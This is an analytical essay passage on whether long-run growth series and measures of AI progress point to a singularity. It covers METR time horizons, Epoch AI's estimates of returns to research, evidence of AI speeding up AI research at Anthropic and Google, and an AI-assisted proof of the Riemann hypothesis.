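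The overall rise isn't one smooth curve either. In *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"* (2014), Chaisson finds that each type of system rises sharply for a limited time, and then some of the curves begin to flatten. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) reports, for example, that the value for plants rose nearly tenfold over a few hundred million years. The long upward trend comes from new types of system rising as older ones level off.

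### Comparing and joining the curves

| Series | Period | Shape | Plateaus and declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest genomes | 4 billion to 65 million years ago | Roughly exponential, with a jump | Can't show a decline |
| Steps in stone tools | 3.3 million to 10,000 years ago | Nearly flat, then rising | Nearly flat for 2.7 million years |
| Seshat score | Neolithic to industrialization | Rising, possibly in stages | Some societies stall or collapse |
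| Morris's index | Last Ice Age to 2000 | Long ceiling, then a steep rise | No lasting gain from AD 100 to 1700 |
| Energy rate density | Early universe to the present | Successive rises | Some types level off |

None of these series clearly favours a hyperbola on its own. A hyperbola fits the genome data poorly, the tool data can't rule out a weak one, and the Seshat score can't be used to test for one. Morris's index accelerates overall, but it stayed below a ceiling for a long time, which fits a change of growth rate better than a single accelerating law.

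These measures could easily look hyperbolic, however, if they were joined end to end. The doubling time is about 340 million years for functional DNA, 400,000 years for the number of steps in making stone tools after the flat stretch, and 40 years for Morris's Western score in the twentieth century. Someone looking for growth in a short recent period has to choose a measure that doubles within it, so the doubling times will shrink toward the present even if no single measure grows hyperbolically.

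Anyone combining the measures of genomes, tools and societies would also have to decide how many base pairs equal one step in making a tool, and how many steps equal one point on Morris's index. The data don't determine these conversion rates. Energy rate density doesn't need them because it has a common unit, but its long rise still depends on switching from stars to animals to societies.

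## Measurements of AI progress

The feedback between population and ideas weakened when birth rates fell, and steady progress now requires ever more researchers. AI could restart that feedback without population growth, because a company can run more copies of a model by adding chips. Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models.

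### When automated research leads to a singularity

Faster research isn't enough for a singularity. Each doubling of capability must also make the next doubling come sooner. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* expresses this condition with a standard equation for the growth of ideas:

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort and θ sets the scale. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and the scale exponent B equals λ − β. Growth has a singularity only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort", is above 1.

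The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | B | Next three doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.15, 1.33 and 1.53 years | infinite |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 and 1 year | infinite |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.87, 0.76 and 0.66 years | 7.7 years |

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, using the number of tests as the measure of effort. This estimate is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could be slightly above it.

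The median estimates of r for four other kinds of software, including computer vision and programs that solve logic problems, are above 1. These estimates are much weaker evidence, because each is based on a single average rate of progress and a count of researchers who published papers. For the whole US economy, estimates of r are only 0.25 to 0.32.

The equation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, software research could slow with a fixed stock of chips, even if AI supplied unlimited labour. Epoch AI therefore doesn't see strong evidence that software alone could produce a singularity, though it thinks growth would probably accelerate if research is automated and the stock of chips also grows.

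Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development and contributes to more than 90%. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude helping people with the rest.

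New ideas can also become harder to find within a single project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the 78th record. The best two made training 1% and 1.5% faster, while METR estimates that people achieve about a 1% speedup for every $2,500. The tested models predate the strongest current ones, and gains are unusually hard to find in a heavily optimized program.

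### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a logistic curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

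The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and a computer can score the answers. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in late 2025.

In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR (2026) gives the resulting doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
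|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, the first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The two columns cover mostly the same models, so the choice of tasks explains much of the difference in the lower rows. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for later models, which made growth look faster.

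Doubling times that shorten toward the present could indicate a singularity, since under hyperbolic growth they fall linearly to zero at t*. But the periods in the table overlap, and the estimate of t* depends heavily on which ones an analyst uses. If each doubling time for the new tasks is placed at the middle of its period, a line through the first two reaches zero in about 2028. A line through the last two reaches zero around the beginning of 2026, but no singularity occurred then.

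### One exponential, two exponentials or a singularity

METR fits an exponential curve to AI models' time horizons. In March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted the horizons since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but most of the recent models came out after that comparison.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) ran a fairer test by fitting eight curves to early data and judging them on later data. It used four measures: METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), a mathematics index and a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed acceleration, and the fourth did not. Across the first three, two separate trends fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend for reasoning models rose two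 to three times as fast.

For METR's data, the two-trend model is two exponentials with a break in 2024, and neither has a singularity. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the test can't identify the exact form of the growth. The test also didn't include the simplest hyperbola. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon before fitting, so its "hyperbolic" curve is a hyperbola in the logarithm rather than in the horizon itself.

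An early miss can also make a forecast look worse than it is. The scenario *AI 2027* included a superexponential curve projecting that AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. In August 2025, GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, which a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called strong evidence against the curve. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than projected.

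Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* proposes fitting METR's time-horizon series with the log-periodic formula that Sornette developed for crashes, because forecasters would then have to name a critical date and make other predictions that could prove them wrong. He concedes that the series is too short to estimate the formula's seven constants. In the version he suggests, the horizon remains finite on the critical date, but its growth rate becomes infinite.

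The horizon could become infinite without the AI's capability becoming infinite. Suppose an AI makes fatal errors at a constant rate of e per hour of human work. Its chance of completing a task of T hours is then exp(−e·T), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/e. If engineers cut e by the same amount every year until it reached zero, the horizon would follow an exact hyperbola. The singularity would be the date when the AI stopped making fatal errors on this kind of task, but its speed and originality could stay the same.

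### When the tasks run out

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the AI fails. The January set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. It now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days. Errors that large at the end of the series could easily create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

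In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse where success is hard to check. For example, when the models designed new AI tests for METR, its staff judged none of the tests useful.

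Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are artificial and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, every horizon would change by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection matters more for acceleration if, as Naam argues, the gap between test tasks and real work is growing. Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures more than 30 times as long.

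OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures that partly support Naam. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to these figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same calculation shows almost no growth in the 80% horizon, from 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are rough because each month has only two data points, and the 80% estimates are especially uncertain because they are for tasks much shorter than those measured. Still, they show that the same data can suggest rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen. In METR's tests, however, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

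### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November after 11 weeks of access to the company's data. Zvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

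METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that share very uncertain. It also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify the 80% estimate. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

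The speed-up is good evidence against a single exponential for Anthropic's models, but one doubling of the growth rate isn't enough to distinguish a jump to a faster exponential from a singularity. On any power-law curve with a singularity at time t*, the growth rate doubles when the time remaining halves. The middle of METR's earlier period is about January 2025, 21 months before October 2026, so a doubling between those dates would put t* another 21 months ahead, in the middle of 2028. If the true speed-up is 3, t* is September 2027, and if it is 1.3, t* is August 2032. If Anthropic moved to a faster exponential instead, the curve has no singularity to date.

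These possibilities will soon be easier to tell apart. If progress follows the curve that ends in mid-2028, its speed should double again by about September 2027, to four times the earlier rate. That curve is wrong if progress is still near twice the earlier rate at that point.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in AI progress. A Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives the figures. Google's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points per month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference isn't statistically significant. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. Google attributed its Argon model's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

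Google's and Anthropic's results differ less than they seem to. Google's index rose 30% faster, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, and a few months of data can't distinguish a 30% speed-up from none. In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent gains (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). His statement and the October report could both be true, though they sound quite different, because Google had released more models by then. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (unwire.hk, 2026) also points out that the interview gave no size for the effect.

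Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than company trends can. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those randomly assigned the newer Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covered only one, easily measured task. A company's overall progress also depends on choosing the right tasks and waiting for experiments to finish.

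### Algorithms and computing power

Better algorithms let a model reach the same ability with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that the computation needed halves roughly every 4.6 months, about a sixfold reduction each year. This single average rate can't show whether the improvement is speeding up.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the recent speed-up. That would fit METR's finding about training compute at Anthropic. It would also make a software feedback loop more plausible, since capabilities could speed up without training runs growing faster. But if finding better algorithms takes ever more experiments, the growth of the chip supply could still limit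 the loop.

The timing of the acceleration also depends on the measure. OpenAI has published how well its models predict unseen text after their first stage of training. Zvi notes that this ability hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and then improved quickly. METR's horizons grew rapidly during those years, mainly because companies improved the later stages of training. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

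### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The proof shows that AI can now help make discoveries of the highest rank, which a test of short programming tasks could not show. But it is a single event, so we can't calculate a growth rate from it. The 167 years that the problem stood open don't measure its difficulty either, since Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than 350 years and people proved it in the 1990s without AI.

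Researchers could track AI-made discoveries over time by fixing a list of open problems in advance and counting how many AI solves each year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven prize problems in 2000, including the Riemann hypothesis. Using this list would avoid the bias of choosing problems after they are solved, but seven problems are too few to fit a curve. With a longer list, the rate of solutions would still eventually fall as the problems ran out, even if AI kept improving.

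### A law that spans millennia

METR's series covers about seven years, less than a thousandth of the 12,000 years in Roodman's output data. No one can extend it backwards, because no machine before the recent language models could do these tasks. Joining it to older records would raise the same problems as joining genomes to stone tools, especially as analysts now measure AI because it improves so quickly. Modis counts AI as a milestone, which avoids converting between units but leaves out the measurements of its progress.

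AI data can test the mechanism behind a long-run growth law more directly than they can test the law itself. If returns to research are above 1 once AI does most of the research, the feedback that Kremer and Roodman describe could operate again without population growth. It would then have to appear in the older series as well, first as faster productivity growth and later as faster growth in world output. But a feedback that depends on a recent invention wouldn't show that the same constants had governed growth since the Stone Age. It would fit at least as well with Hanson's account, in which a new source of growth starts small and eventually becomes dominant.
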